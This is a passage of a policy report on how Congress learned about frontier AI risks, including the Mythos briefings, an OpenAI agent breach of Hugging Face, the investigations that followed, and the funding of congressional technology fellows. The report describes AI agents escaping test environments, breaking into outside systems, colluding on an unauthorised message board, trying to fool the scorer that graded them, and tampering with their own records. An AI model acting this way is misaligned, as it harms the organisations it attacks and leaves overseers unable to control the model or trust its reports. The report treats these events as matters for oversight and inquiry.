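The British tests support Anthropic's general warning, but they measured the ability to attack a network and couldn't confirm that Mythos had found thousands of flaws. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence on Mythos's ability to find flaws and to attack networks in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months, in tests that mostly measure how well a model can exploit known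 flaws.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. Organisations with access did report many more flaws, but Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use of the model, and an older model might have found many of the same ones if organisations had spent heavily on it. In curl, heavily checked software for transferring data, Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that Mythos was better than the tools the project already used.

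This matters for the conclusion the committee aide drew in May. If Mythos is mainly better at exploiting flaws, federal agencies might do much of the urgent searching and repair with cheaper models they can already get. A demonstration of Mythos alone couldn't show whether that is its main advantage. The presenters would also have had to run an older model on the same software with the same budget.

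### Do developers use alarm to win favourable rules?

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that a company or industry gets the rules meant to control it written in its favour. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was harming startups. The worry is that strict rules may protect a large company from competition, even though they cost it money, because it can afford lawyers and safety tests that a small competitor can't.

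Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejected the charge and that the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company. Sacks had his own interests, since venture capitalists make money from startups. He was complaining about state AI laws, whereas export controls mainly burden Chinese companies and American chip sellers. A similar suspicion still applies to export controls, because they would hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals.

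The main defence of the briefings is that legislators need information that only developers have. The committee requested Anthropic's testimony in 2025, and its Democrats asked for a classified briefing after the May demonstration. Chairman Andrew Garbarino told Axios that such meetings help ensure Congress is "asking the right questions". Legislators would be worse off if companies disclosed dangerous abilities only when forced to. But developers aren't the only source. By April the AI Security Institute had tested Mythos and could have told legislators where it failed as well as where it succeeded. Press accounts of the May briefing don't mention any outside expert in the room.

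Other experts can change a discussion. At a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable in April, several members were worried by what Anthropic had said about Mythos, and one asked whether humanity might be engineering its own destruction. AP reports that Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, replied that he didn't think AI would kill us, but that the government should seriously fund safety research.

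Most of what outsiders could test about Mythos supported Anthropic, which counts against the claim of fear-mongering. It doesn't settle the charge of capture, because a company can use an accurate warning to get a rule it wants for commercial reasons. Legislators would learn more by asking whether the rule would reduce the danger, whether it would bind the company as tightly as its rivals, and whether the company asks for the same thing in private as in public. The remedy in the Alibaba letter fits the danger poorly, since chip controls don't stop false accounts. Nobody outside the room can compare Clark's private remarks in March with his public testimony.

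Events in June weaken the simplest version of the regulatory capture argument. Two days after the date on Anthropic's letter about Alibaba, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models because officials feared that military intelligence users in China and elsewhere could use them. Anthropic responded by switching off access worldwide, as Freifeld reports. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes worries that an organisation had gained access to Mythos, although it was unclear how. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that House members from both parties then demanded an explanation.

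The restrictions suggest that Anthropic did not control its regulators, but they reveal little about its motives, because the strategy Sacks accused it of pursuing may have failed. Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos may even have made the restrictions easier to justify. The episode shows that frightening officials is commercially risky, which gives a company some reason not to exaggerate.

A company's disclosures are better evidence when they really do hurt the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* discusses Anthropic's admission, in the model's system card, that earlier versions of Mythos had behaved recklessly and deceptively. One had escaped from a restricted test environment and publicized how it did it. A purely self-serving company might have left that out, though a cynic could reply that stories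 like this also advertise how powerful the model is.

Anthropic's disclosures that summer are harder to read as advertising. After OpenAI revealed in July that its agents had broken into another company's systems, Anthropic searched its own records and announced three incidents in which its models had attacked real organisations during tests. In a letter to Amodei on 2 September, Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, summarised what the company had told him about them. The earliest incident dated from April, and Anthropic had missed it for about three months. In another, a model reasoned that its action would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation.

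Greg Casar was still dissatisfied. He said Anthropic had refused to release the logs and had not fully answered most of his questions. It had not told him how many times in the past year its models had acted outside their permitted environment, or whether it could now rule out further incidents among the 141,006 test runs it had reviewed. It had assured him that the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented the behaviour, but nobody outside the company could check this without the logs. Anthropic did agree to an independent review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

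When Anthropic demonstrated Mythos to the committee in May, it didn't know that one of its models had already attacked a real organisation. This weakens the argument that legislators can rely on developers because developers know their models best.

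## How did findings about the Hugging Face breach reach Congress?

OpenAI was also slow to learn what its models had done. In July 2026 it was testing AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, and many of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the next four months, the news reached Congress through company statements, an advocacy letter, an outside investigation, the press and a private briefing.

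### The July disclosures

Hugging Face announced in mid-July that an AI agent had compromised its systems. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) confirmed that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards for the test. According to OpenAI, the models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, and a more capable unreleased model.

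OpenAI called these findings preliminary and did not say how many agents had taken part or how long it took to notice them. Fortune (2026) reports that AI executives demanded more detail, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions on 23 July. Five days later, OpenAI added that the unreleased model was a research prototype and that the models had also got into four accounts on other services. Hugging Face published its own account at about the same time, in a report that was 23 pages long, according to Fortune.

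By the end of July, both companies agreed that OpenAI's models had carried out the attack without a human directing it. Nobody outside OpenAI had published an analysis of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI had not asked Congress for anything in these statements, but it had promised a technical report and an outside assessment.

### The open letter of 31 July

Before the reports came out, more than 40 organisations and ten individuals, most of them academics, signed *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, as well as climate groups, voting-rights groups and an association of voice actors.

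They asked Congress to investigate immediately and to examine whether AI developers needed stricter laws and independent oversight. They also wanted states to keep the power to pass stronger rules. They did not ask members to back a particular bill.

The signatories relied on the companies' statements and on news stories, and had no evidence of their own. They linked to both, so an aide could trace most claims to a source. The outside investigators were finishing their first visit to OpenAI on the day the signatories published.

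The letter shows some signs of haste. It refers to the 2025 campaign in which attackers used Anthropic's Claude as the "GTIG cyber campaign", but GTIG is a threat-intelligence team at Google. Anthropic called the attackers GTG-1002. A stray "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence about voluntary commitments. The signatories also left out three attacks by Anthropic's models, which the company had disclosed a day earlier. Those attacks were a much closer parallel than the 2025 campaign, in which people deliberately used a model for hacking.

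House Democrats made similar requests on 10 August. Nineteen members asked Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule public hearings with the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs*. Some of them also wrote to the companies for more information. Asking for a hearing requires much less evidence than a bill does, and the members still didn't know what had caused the incidents or whether anyone had been negligent. They wanted the hearings to answer those questions.

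Rep. George Whitesides also introduced a bill that month. His office's announcement, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, cites the breach in support of monitoring how well AI systems can do AI research by themselves. The breach is rather weak evidence for that bill, because it showed that agents could hack a company and evade controls, which is a different ability from designing a better model.

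### What the investigators found

OpenAI and the outside investigators both published their findings on 26 August. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. They had spent six days at OpenAI.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had intended to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

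Many of the agents could not complete their tasks as instructed, so they looked for a way to fool the software that would score them. The investigators concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that software worked, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI had given a different account in July.

OpenAI mainly blamed the internal research model in its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and acknowledged that the agents' actions conflicted with the goals of their tasks. In its technical report, OpenAI (2026) also argued that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident. The investigators thought those safeguards would probably have blocked many of the actions, but they did not test this and had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out.

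Their investigation was only partly independent. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could cover, supplied the records and could remove non-public information from the published text. The investigators also admitted that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

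Because the team had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to read them. The model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

These problems affect the findings about why the agents attacked more than the findings about how many there were. The team could trace messages to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that it had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. But its account of their motives depends on interpreting passages, many of which an unreliable model had selected.

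The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI had handled the incident. In July, METR had called for independent investigations that would also look for root causes. The Decoder reports that METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months. The summary of the August report contains no request to Congress.

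### Checking the letter against the reports

The letter's main claims look like this beside the evidence available by late August:

| What the signatories wrote | What the later evidence supports | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "An advanced OpenAI system" carried out the attack | About 700 agents took part. About 95% were copies of the research model and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol | Changed |
| The system escaped through a previously unknown software flaw | OpenAI reported this in July, and the later accounts are consistent with it | Held up |
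| It acted "to accomplish its assigned objective" | Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and mainly wanted to learn how to fool the scorer | Changed |
| It was active outside its test environment for about four days | Activity against Hugging Face lasted three to four days, but agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July | Incomplete |
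| OpenAI did not notice for a week | Wijk and colleagues did not investigate this, but House members later attributed the same admission to OpenAI | Held up, on OpenAI's word |
| The attack also affected a customer's account at Modal Labs, a cloud company | This was correct, but OpenAI had already reported four accounts on four services | Incomplete |

The most important omission was the cooperation between agents. A legislator who pictures one escaped system might ask for stronger barriers around each model, but because hundreds of agents were helping each other, she would also need to ask who monitors their communications.

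The signatories also could not have known that the agents had tried to tamper with their own records. Wijk and colleagues found successful alterations, all small, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. An expert reading the logs that the House Democrats demanded would therefore also have to check whether they were accurate.

The case for the letter's main request, an investigation, was if anything stronger after 26 August. But if an aide had copied the letter's description into a speech for her boss, it would have been out of date within a month.

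Some later retellings were less accurate than the report they described. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) says "thousands" of agents collaborated on the message board, but the investigators counted about 1,200. NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) says agents tried to hide their actions from human supervisors. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was always to trick the automated scorer. The difference matters because an agent that plans to deceive its human overseers is more worrying than one that cheats on a test.

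### Senator Hawley's inquiry and the House letter

On 9 September Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation with a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He asked 16 questions and requested answers and documents by 1 October. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* quotes him as saying that "new, disturbing evidence" had prompted the inquiry.

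Much of that evidence came from the METR and Redwood report. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) shows that Hawley mostly used the report's figures accurately but sometimes went further than the report did. He wrote that there was evidence OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. The investigators had not looked into when OpenAI found out, so their report can't support that accusation, although other evidence might.

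Hawley also complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" about the main model. The investigators noted that OpenAI had removed some information about how it trained and used that model. They said nothing important to their conclusions was missing apart from the redactions they had marked. Hawley correctly pointed out that the investigators could not run the model themselves. OpenAI told them it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

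Hawley acknowledged that the assessment was limited and sensibly gave that as a reason to investigate further. But *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he also drew on warnings that AI could threaten human existence, which the investigation of one breach could not establish. Before he had OpenAI's answers, and two days before they were due, he published an article calling for mandatory testing of new models.

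Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator from Maryland, separately asked OpenAI on 10 September to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. OpenAI told both senators that it had already investigated and published a detailed report, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*.

LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reports that OpenAI contacted several congressional offices on 9 September to urge them to pass national AI safety legislation. It supported independent assessments and incident reporting, among other rules. OpenAI was therefore advocating for a particular kind of law while it was also the subject of the inquiry and the main source of the evidence.

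Six days after Hawley's letter, ten House members, three of them Republicans, asked the leaders of both parties to advance legislation on AI oversight, security and transparency. They cited the METR and Redwood figures, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*. They also argued that Congress couldn't rely on companies to choose which incidents to report. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* adds that the members cited OpenAI's admission that it didn't know about the hack for about a week.

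On 8 September, researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic and accused AI companies of putting competition ahead of safety. According to LaCasse, people familiar with talks on a bipartisan Senate bill told Semafor that his resignation was the main motive for the bill. If they were right, his resignation influenced those senators more than the technical findings from an investigation with 1,300 transcripts.

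### Senator Sanders's closed briefing

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who wanted to pause advanced AI development, invited his colleagues to an hour-long private briefing on 16 September. According to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*, the invited speakers were Cotra; Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute; and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible.

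*O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026), a HuffPost Greece article relaying NBC News, confirms that Hinton met senators and House members. It mentions other AI safety experts without naming them, so it doesn't separately confirm that Cotra and Tegmark appeared as planned. John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican senator there. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, told reporters after the session that time to gain real control over AI agents had nearly run out. The speakers were not under oath, and nobody kept a transcript.

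All three invited speakers had publicly warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. None came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, as The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) points out, whereas the Senate's 2023 forums on AI had included technology executives. Tegmark's institute had signed the July letter, and METR does the kind of outside testing that several proposals would require, so The Next Web is too generous when it describes the speakers as having no direct stake in how Congress writes the rules.

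Cotra could offer senators a different kind of evidence from a forecaster's because she was describing what had already happened. If a senator doubted the figure of 700 agents, she could explain how her team had counted them and which records it lacked, and another team with access could repeat the count. Transcripts also provide evidence on the harder question of motive.

Asked how long Congress had to act, Hinton made his best-known remark: "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." HuffPost Greece reports that he said this to reporters after the briefing, while NDTV Profit reports that he said it during the briefing. He argued that AI was already designing better AI, and that many researchers now expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a few years. Earlier predictions had put it 30 or 50 years away.

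No one can check such a forecast in advance, and other researchers expect superintelligence much later or doubt that current methods will produce it. The one-year figure also depends on a second guess about how far ahead of superintelligence Congress would need to act. Hinton may be right, and his opinion carries some weight because he knows the field, but no one can derive a date from the breach itself. Hinton called it a "little Chernobyl", and a senator who had just heard an investigator's detailed account of it might trust the forecast too much. Cotra would also have been forecasting if she went on to say what future agents might do.

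The public objections came from politicians. HuffPost Greece reports that Hinton had proposed mandatory shutdown mechanisms for advanced models, and that Rand Paul, a Republican senator from Kentucky, worried about the effect on innovation. Paul must have said so outside the briefing, since Kennedy was the only Republican senator there. President Trump had called fears about AI a "hoax" two days earlier. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* reports that Johnson had said Congress was less qualified to write the rules than the people developing the technology. Neither Trump nor Johnson was responding to the briefing, and neither disputed a specific finding about the breach. It would have been more useful for the senators to hear from a scientist who accepted METR's account but rejected Hinton's timetable.

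### The November caucus

Congress had still not acted by the end of September. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, asked the Senate on 29 September to pass a bill by unanimous consent. The bill would have created a federal AI safety board and required frontier developers to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected that it gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power.

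On 19 November, after the midterm elections, three House members announced an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group that can't pass legislation. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) lists 26 founding members in addition to the three co-chairs. Seven of those members and one co-chair are Republicans. In *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, Smalley (2026) considers the number of Republicans notable because the White House opposed regulating AI.

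Many of the legislators who joined were already involved. They included six of the ten House members who signed the September letter; Greg Casar, who had led the August requests for information; and both sponsors of the August bill. This fits Hall and Deardorff's theory that outside information mostly helps legislators who already care about a subject, though it doesn't rule out that the breach also interested new ones.

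The caucus plans to endorse bipartisan bills and arrange briefings by developers, technical experts and officials soon after any serious incident. It also offers to connect offices with outside experts. These briefings and contacts could help members question a company's first account sooner, if the experts the caucus invites are free to disagree with the company and with each other.

The co-chairs' announcement came twelve weeks after the METR and Redwood report but omitted its main finding about coordination. They wrote that "an experimental OpenAI agent" had escaped and breached Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Smalley's news report also described a single agent.

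## Who pays the technology fellows in congressional offices, and does it matter?

The new House caucus offers to connect offices with outside experts, but some offices already have their own expert, a technology fellow who usually stays for about a year. When a developer publishes a system card, the fellow can read it that day and tell colleagues what it leaves out. Outside organizations pay for this help and the office pays nothing, which raises the question of what those organizations want from it.

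Congress had fellows long before it took an interest in AI. The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) lists nearly 100 programmes for fellows and interns. Their sponsors include scientific societies, the armed forces and groups with an interest in particular laws, such as the American Nuclear Society.

### How a fellowship works

TechCongress, a non-profit that places engineers and other technologists in Congress, explains its selection process in *Application & Fellowship Resources*. Applicants write two essays and a memo on technology policy. Reviewers first read the applications without names, then interview candidates in two rounds. They look for people who have technical ability and can explain technology to colleagues with no background in it.

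New fellows spend three weeks learning how Congress works. The 2026 class learned how to write memos and plan hearings, and toured the Congressional Research Service, according to TechCongress. Fellows also visit universities, civil society groups and technology companies.

Fellows then spend about three weeks finding an office. TechCongress sends their biographies to offices in both chambers and makes introductions, but fellows and offices choose each other. In *How to host a fellow*, TechCongress encourages fellows to ask whether an office's priorities and politics match their own. An office can make an offer without permission from TechCongress or an ethics committee.

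Fellows report to a senior aide, such as the legislative director. *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship*, TechCongress's notice for 2027, lists their duties as researching policy, educating members and staff, preparing hearings, building coalitions and writing legislation. Fellows can draft bills, although TechCongress says few see one pass during their term. Their supervisors don't have to report to TechCongress, but fellows agree to write and speak about their experience for the organisation from time to time.

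TechCongress pays its fellows' whole stipend, and congressional ethics rules forbid the host office from adding to it. A Senate office must register the fellow with the Ethics Committee within 30 days and file again every quarter. Fellows must follow the same rules as House and Senate employees on gifts, solicitation and payment for speeches, and some must disclose their finances. Because a fellow isn't supposed to replace a permanent employee, TechCongress doesn't place its fellows in the same office two years in a row.

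TechCongress also requires each fellow to sign a statement that she has no disqualifying conflict of interest. The statement covers her past and future work, her board seats and other income, and the interests of her partner and dependants. These safeguards deal mainly with the fellow's own interests, so a fellow with no investments and no second job could still work on a bill that matters a great deal to her programme's funders.

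### Where the money comes from

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run its fellowships since 1973. Other scientific societies select and pay many of the congressional fellows it trains. TechCongress and the Horizon Institute for Public Service are much younger and focus on technology.

| | AAAS | TechCongress | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing fellows since | 1973 | 2015 | 2022 |
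| Main funders | AAAS and other scientific societies | Several foundations | Good Ventures and other philanthropic donors |
| Size | About 30 fellows in Congress in 2019 | 15 placed in 2026, nearly 140 in total | More than 80 in total by early 2026, many outside Congress |
| Length | One year | Ten months or a year, with short extensions | One or two years |
| Placements | Congress and federal agencies | Congress | Congress, federal agencies and think tanks |

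The TechCongress total comes from Khan's *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*, and the Horizon total comes from a Horizon Institute for Public Service job notice, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*.

In a recruitment notice, TechCongress says it takes no money from companies, that no funder provides more than 20 per cent of its budget, and that funders have no say in who becomes a fellow or where fellows work. Civic Tech Field Guide's *TechCongress Congressional Innovation Fellowship* (2021) records grants from the Knight Foundation of $1 million in 2018 and $2.25 million in 2022. The Packard Foundation's *TechCongress Foundation* lists grants of $450,000 each in 2023 and 2026.

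Horizon grew out of a fellowship that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, started in 2021. Most of the grantmaker's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It recommended about $2.9 million for the 2022 class, which had 15 fellows. Remco Zwetsloot, who ran the fellowship, then turned it into an independent non-profit.

Horizon has found other donors since then, but outsiders can't easily identify them all. According to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings, Horizon received $30.1 million from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. The largest, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation Good Ventures, gave $11.8 million, or 39 per cent. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manage charitable accounts for individual donors.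 Public filings generally don't name those donors, so the filings can't show how much Horizon still depends on its first donors. Filings for later years arrive after a delay.

The programmes also pay differently. TechCongress's early-career stipend is $78,000 a year, almost exactly the median pay of a House legislative assistant in 2024. Horizon advertises salaries of $78,000 to more than $190,000 for 2027, depending on experience. In 2023 most of its fellows earned $105,000. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that he didn't want to pay so much that he attracted people who would later refuse a government salary. The top of the new range seems hard to reconcile with that, although Horizon also recruits senior people and places many of its fellows outside Congress.

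Groups with a narrower purpose have begun to copy the model. The Bitcoin Policy Institute placed its first congressional fellows in January 2026, according to its announcement, *BPI's Inaugural Cohort of Congressional Fellows*. The institute said offices needed expertise as legislation on digital assets advanced. They may well need it, but a group that promotes Bitcoin is an odd choice to provide it.

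### What Politico reported in 2023

Politico's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* found Horizon fellows working on AI or biosecurity for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators closest to the majority leader's plans for AI legislation. Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing that the government license AI developers, had a Horizon fellow who had come directly from OpenAI. Horizon fellows had also worked for the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee.

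Tim Stretton, who runs congressional oversight work at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that this arrangement was a conflict of interest and described it as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". He thought fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, or draft bills and educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers could gain. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021, and one of Open Philanthropy's programme officers sat on Anthropic's board. Both companies might benefit if licensing kept smaller competitors out.

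Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship didn't pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. He said Horizon now operated independently of Open Philanthropy, but didn't answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. A month later he told the Chronicle that Horizon refused donations from anyone who wanted to influence specific policy outcomes.

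Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, denied that money was the motive. The grant to OpenAI had paid for safety work and bought no shares, and the programme officer had no financial stake in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy. Levine also argued that rules for the most capable models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic most. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought the opposite, because only a few large companies could cope with a licensing system.

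The financial part of Stretton's case is fairly weak. A donor who gives away his profits gains little from licensing, and Anthropic's Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing that June because it "looks like picking winners". But Stretton's rule also covers policy interests. Open Philanthropy openly wanted the government to prepare for catastrophic risks from AI, and it paid people who might help write the bills.

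The rule would be drastic if it applied to everyone. The American Nuclear Society's fellow couldn't work on nuclear power, even though an office would presumably want her for that expertise. In the same article, David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, called only for full disclosure of who was backing each fellow. An office could then keep its nuclear expert and ask somebody else to check her work on subjects that matter to her sponsor.

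Politico didn't establish what the fellows had changed. Blumenthal's spokesman wouldn't say whether his fellow was working on licensing. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior aides, and Young's said its biosecurity fellow had limited involvement in AI policy. The Senate Commerce Committee had permanently hired its fellow, who had worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act. Photographs did show two Horizon fellows at a closed Senate forum on AI that September.

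Politico also reported in December 2023 that the AAAS had placed a group of AI fellows in Congress with support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. Stretton's complaint about industry applies more directly here, because Congress could regulate all five companies. An old and respected scientific society ran the programme, which makes crude interference less likely but could also make the companies' money easier to overlook. An aide who hears that a colleague is an AAAS fellow will probably think of a scientist, not of Nvidia. The sponsors don't always want the same thing from Congress. For example, Nvidia loses sales when the government restricts chip exports, while OpenAI has complained to Congress about Chinese rivals.

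### Who becomes a fellow

The funder or the programme decides what sort of person to look for as a fellow, and that choice could affect the evidence an office hears. The best evidence for this concerns Horizon's earliest classes.

When Open Philanthropy was recruiting the first fellows for its Technology Policy Fellowship, the programme compared itself with TechCongress and the AAAS on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Many members of the movement worry about catastrophic AI risk. The programme said it was "particularly excited to support fellows who share OP's focus" on the long-term effects of a few technologies. In a document from August 2022, reported by Politico, the programme still sought people who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, but it also said it valued "ideological diversity"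 and didn't expect candidates to hold any particular worldview.

So the early programme did prefer applicants who shared its funder's interests, though someone can be interested in a risk without believing it is large. A biologist could study engineered pandemics and conclude that AI adds little to the danger. But people who think a risk is negligible seldom build a career on it, and an advertisement on that forum would have reached few of them. Horizon had removed the wording about catastrophic risks from its website by October 2023, and in its notice for 2027 it asks for "demonstrated interest in emerging technology". For the newer classes, the only evidence that Horizon doesn't screen for beliefs is its own statement.

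TechCongress says it avoids candidates with narrow policy agendas, but it has preferences too. It looks for a commitment to a diverse technology policy community and pays $500 to anyone who nominates a successful candidate from an underrepresented group. For 2027, it hopes to recruit one or two specialists in areas such as climate and energy. Anonymous surveys of new fellows in all three programmes, taken before training starts, would show whether views on AI risk differ between programmes.

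### Whom fellows call

A fellow who receives an alarming preprint will probably ask someone she knows about it. Her contacts make her more useful to the office, but they could also pass on a funder's outlook without anyone intending it.

Horizon fellows can spend a year at a think tank before they move to Congress. In 2023 Horizon was placing people at RAND and at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Open Philanthropy had given RAND $15.5 million that spring and the Georgetown centre $97 million since 2019. Both organizations told Politico that funders had no influence over their conclusions. But if a fellow asks a former colleague at RAND about a claim from another group that Open Philanthropy funds, she may think she has two independent opinions when the same donor chose to support both sources.

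Politico also reported that in April 2023 Jeff Alstott of RAND emailed a proposal for licensing advanced AI to members of another policy network. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and asked the email's recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said this was because the proposal wasn't final. Politico didn't report whether any of the 40 were fellows, but the staffers had access to a proposal that outside critics couldn't see.

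The critics were more worried that this network would draw attention away from existing harms such as biased software and the loss of privacy. Raji called the focus on speculative harms "almost like a caricature". Some harms that seemed speculative in 2023 have since happened, as in the Hugging Face breach. But her point about attention still matters, because an aide with two hours a week for AI can't give both subjects enough time.

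TechCongress fellows may have leanings of their own. Former fellows taught the 2026 class about bills on algorithmic accountability and data privacy, which address the harms Raji thought Congress was neglecting. But the two networks overlap, and Horizon fellows joined that class for a tour of Capitol Hill and the event where fellows meet possible host offices.

The office a fellow joins may matter more than the network. Akerlof found that fellows used science to defend existing positions about as often as other staff did, and offices and fellows can look for a political match before they agree to work together. A fellow who distrusts warnings about AI can therefore choose an office that shares that distrust.

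### Where fellows work next

A fellow's term is short, so she has to think about her next job while still advising a legislator. TechCongress holds its first session on job hunting halfway through the fellowship and later provides a career coach. A fellow who hopes to work for an AI company may hesitate to tell her senator that the company's system card is misleading, and one who wants a job at a think tank worried about catastrophic risk may hesitate to say that a frightening demonstration proves little.

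TechCongress reports that about a third of its fellows stay in government, a third go to think tanks or civil society groups, and a third take industry jobs that involve policy. In its recruitment notice, it says that more than two-thirds stay in the public sector, which is consistent with the first breakdown only if "public sector" includes think tanks and civil society groups. By early 2026, 35 of its more than 130 former fellows had become congressional staff. One of them, Connor Sandagata, now advises Senator Cynthia Lummis on AI and export controls.

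In New America's *Bringing Tech Talent to the Halls of Congress*, TechCongress's founder, Travis Moore, mentioned former fellows who had gone to Microsoft and Google, where he thought they could make the companies' products better for the public. By contrast, Founders Pledge found that every Horizon fellow who had finished by the time of its evaluation had stayed in policy or public service, though it thought it was too early to judge the effect on their careers. That evaluation, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, encourages donors to support Horizon.

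These figures show which employers a fellow might want to please, but not whether she changed her advice to please them. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that some former employees of AI companies are quite critical of them, so industry experience may make fellows either more or less sympathetic to the companies. Permanent staff face similar temptations, and LegiStorm's count of congressional aides who became lobbyists suggests that many act on them. A useful study would compare the memos fellows write in their first months with those they write once they are looking for work.

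### Comparing offices with and without fellows

The obvious way to test whether it matters who pays the fellows is to compare the bills, letters and hearings of offices with and without fellows. A researcher could count how often each office cites AI companies, university research or groups that share a donor with the fellowship, and how often it mentions catastrophic risk.

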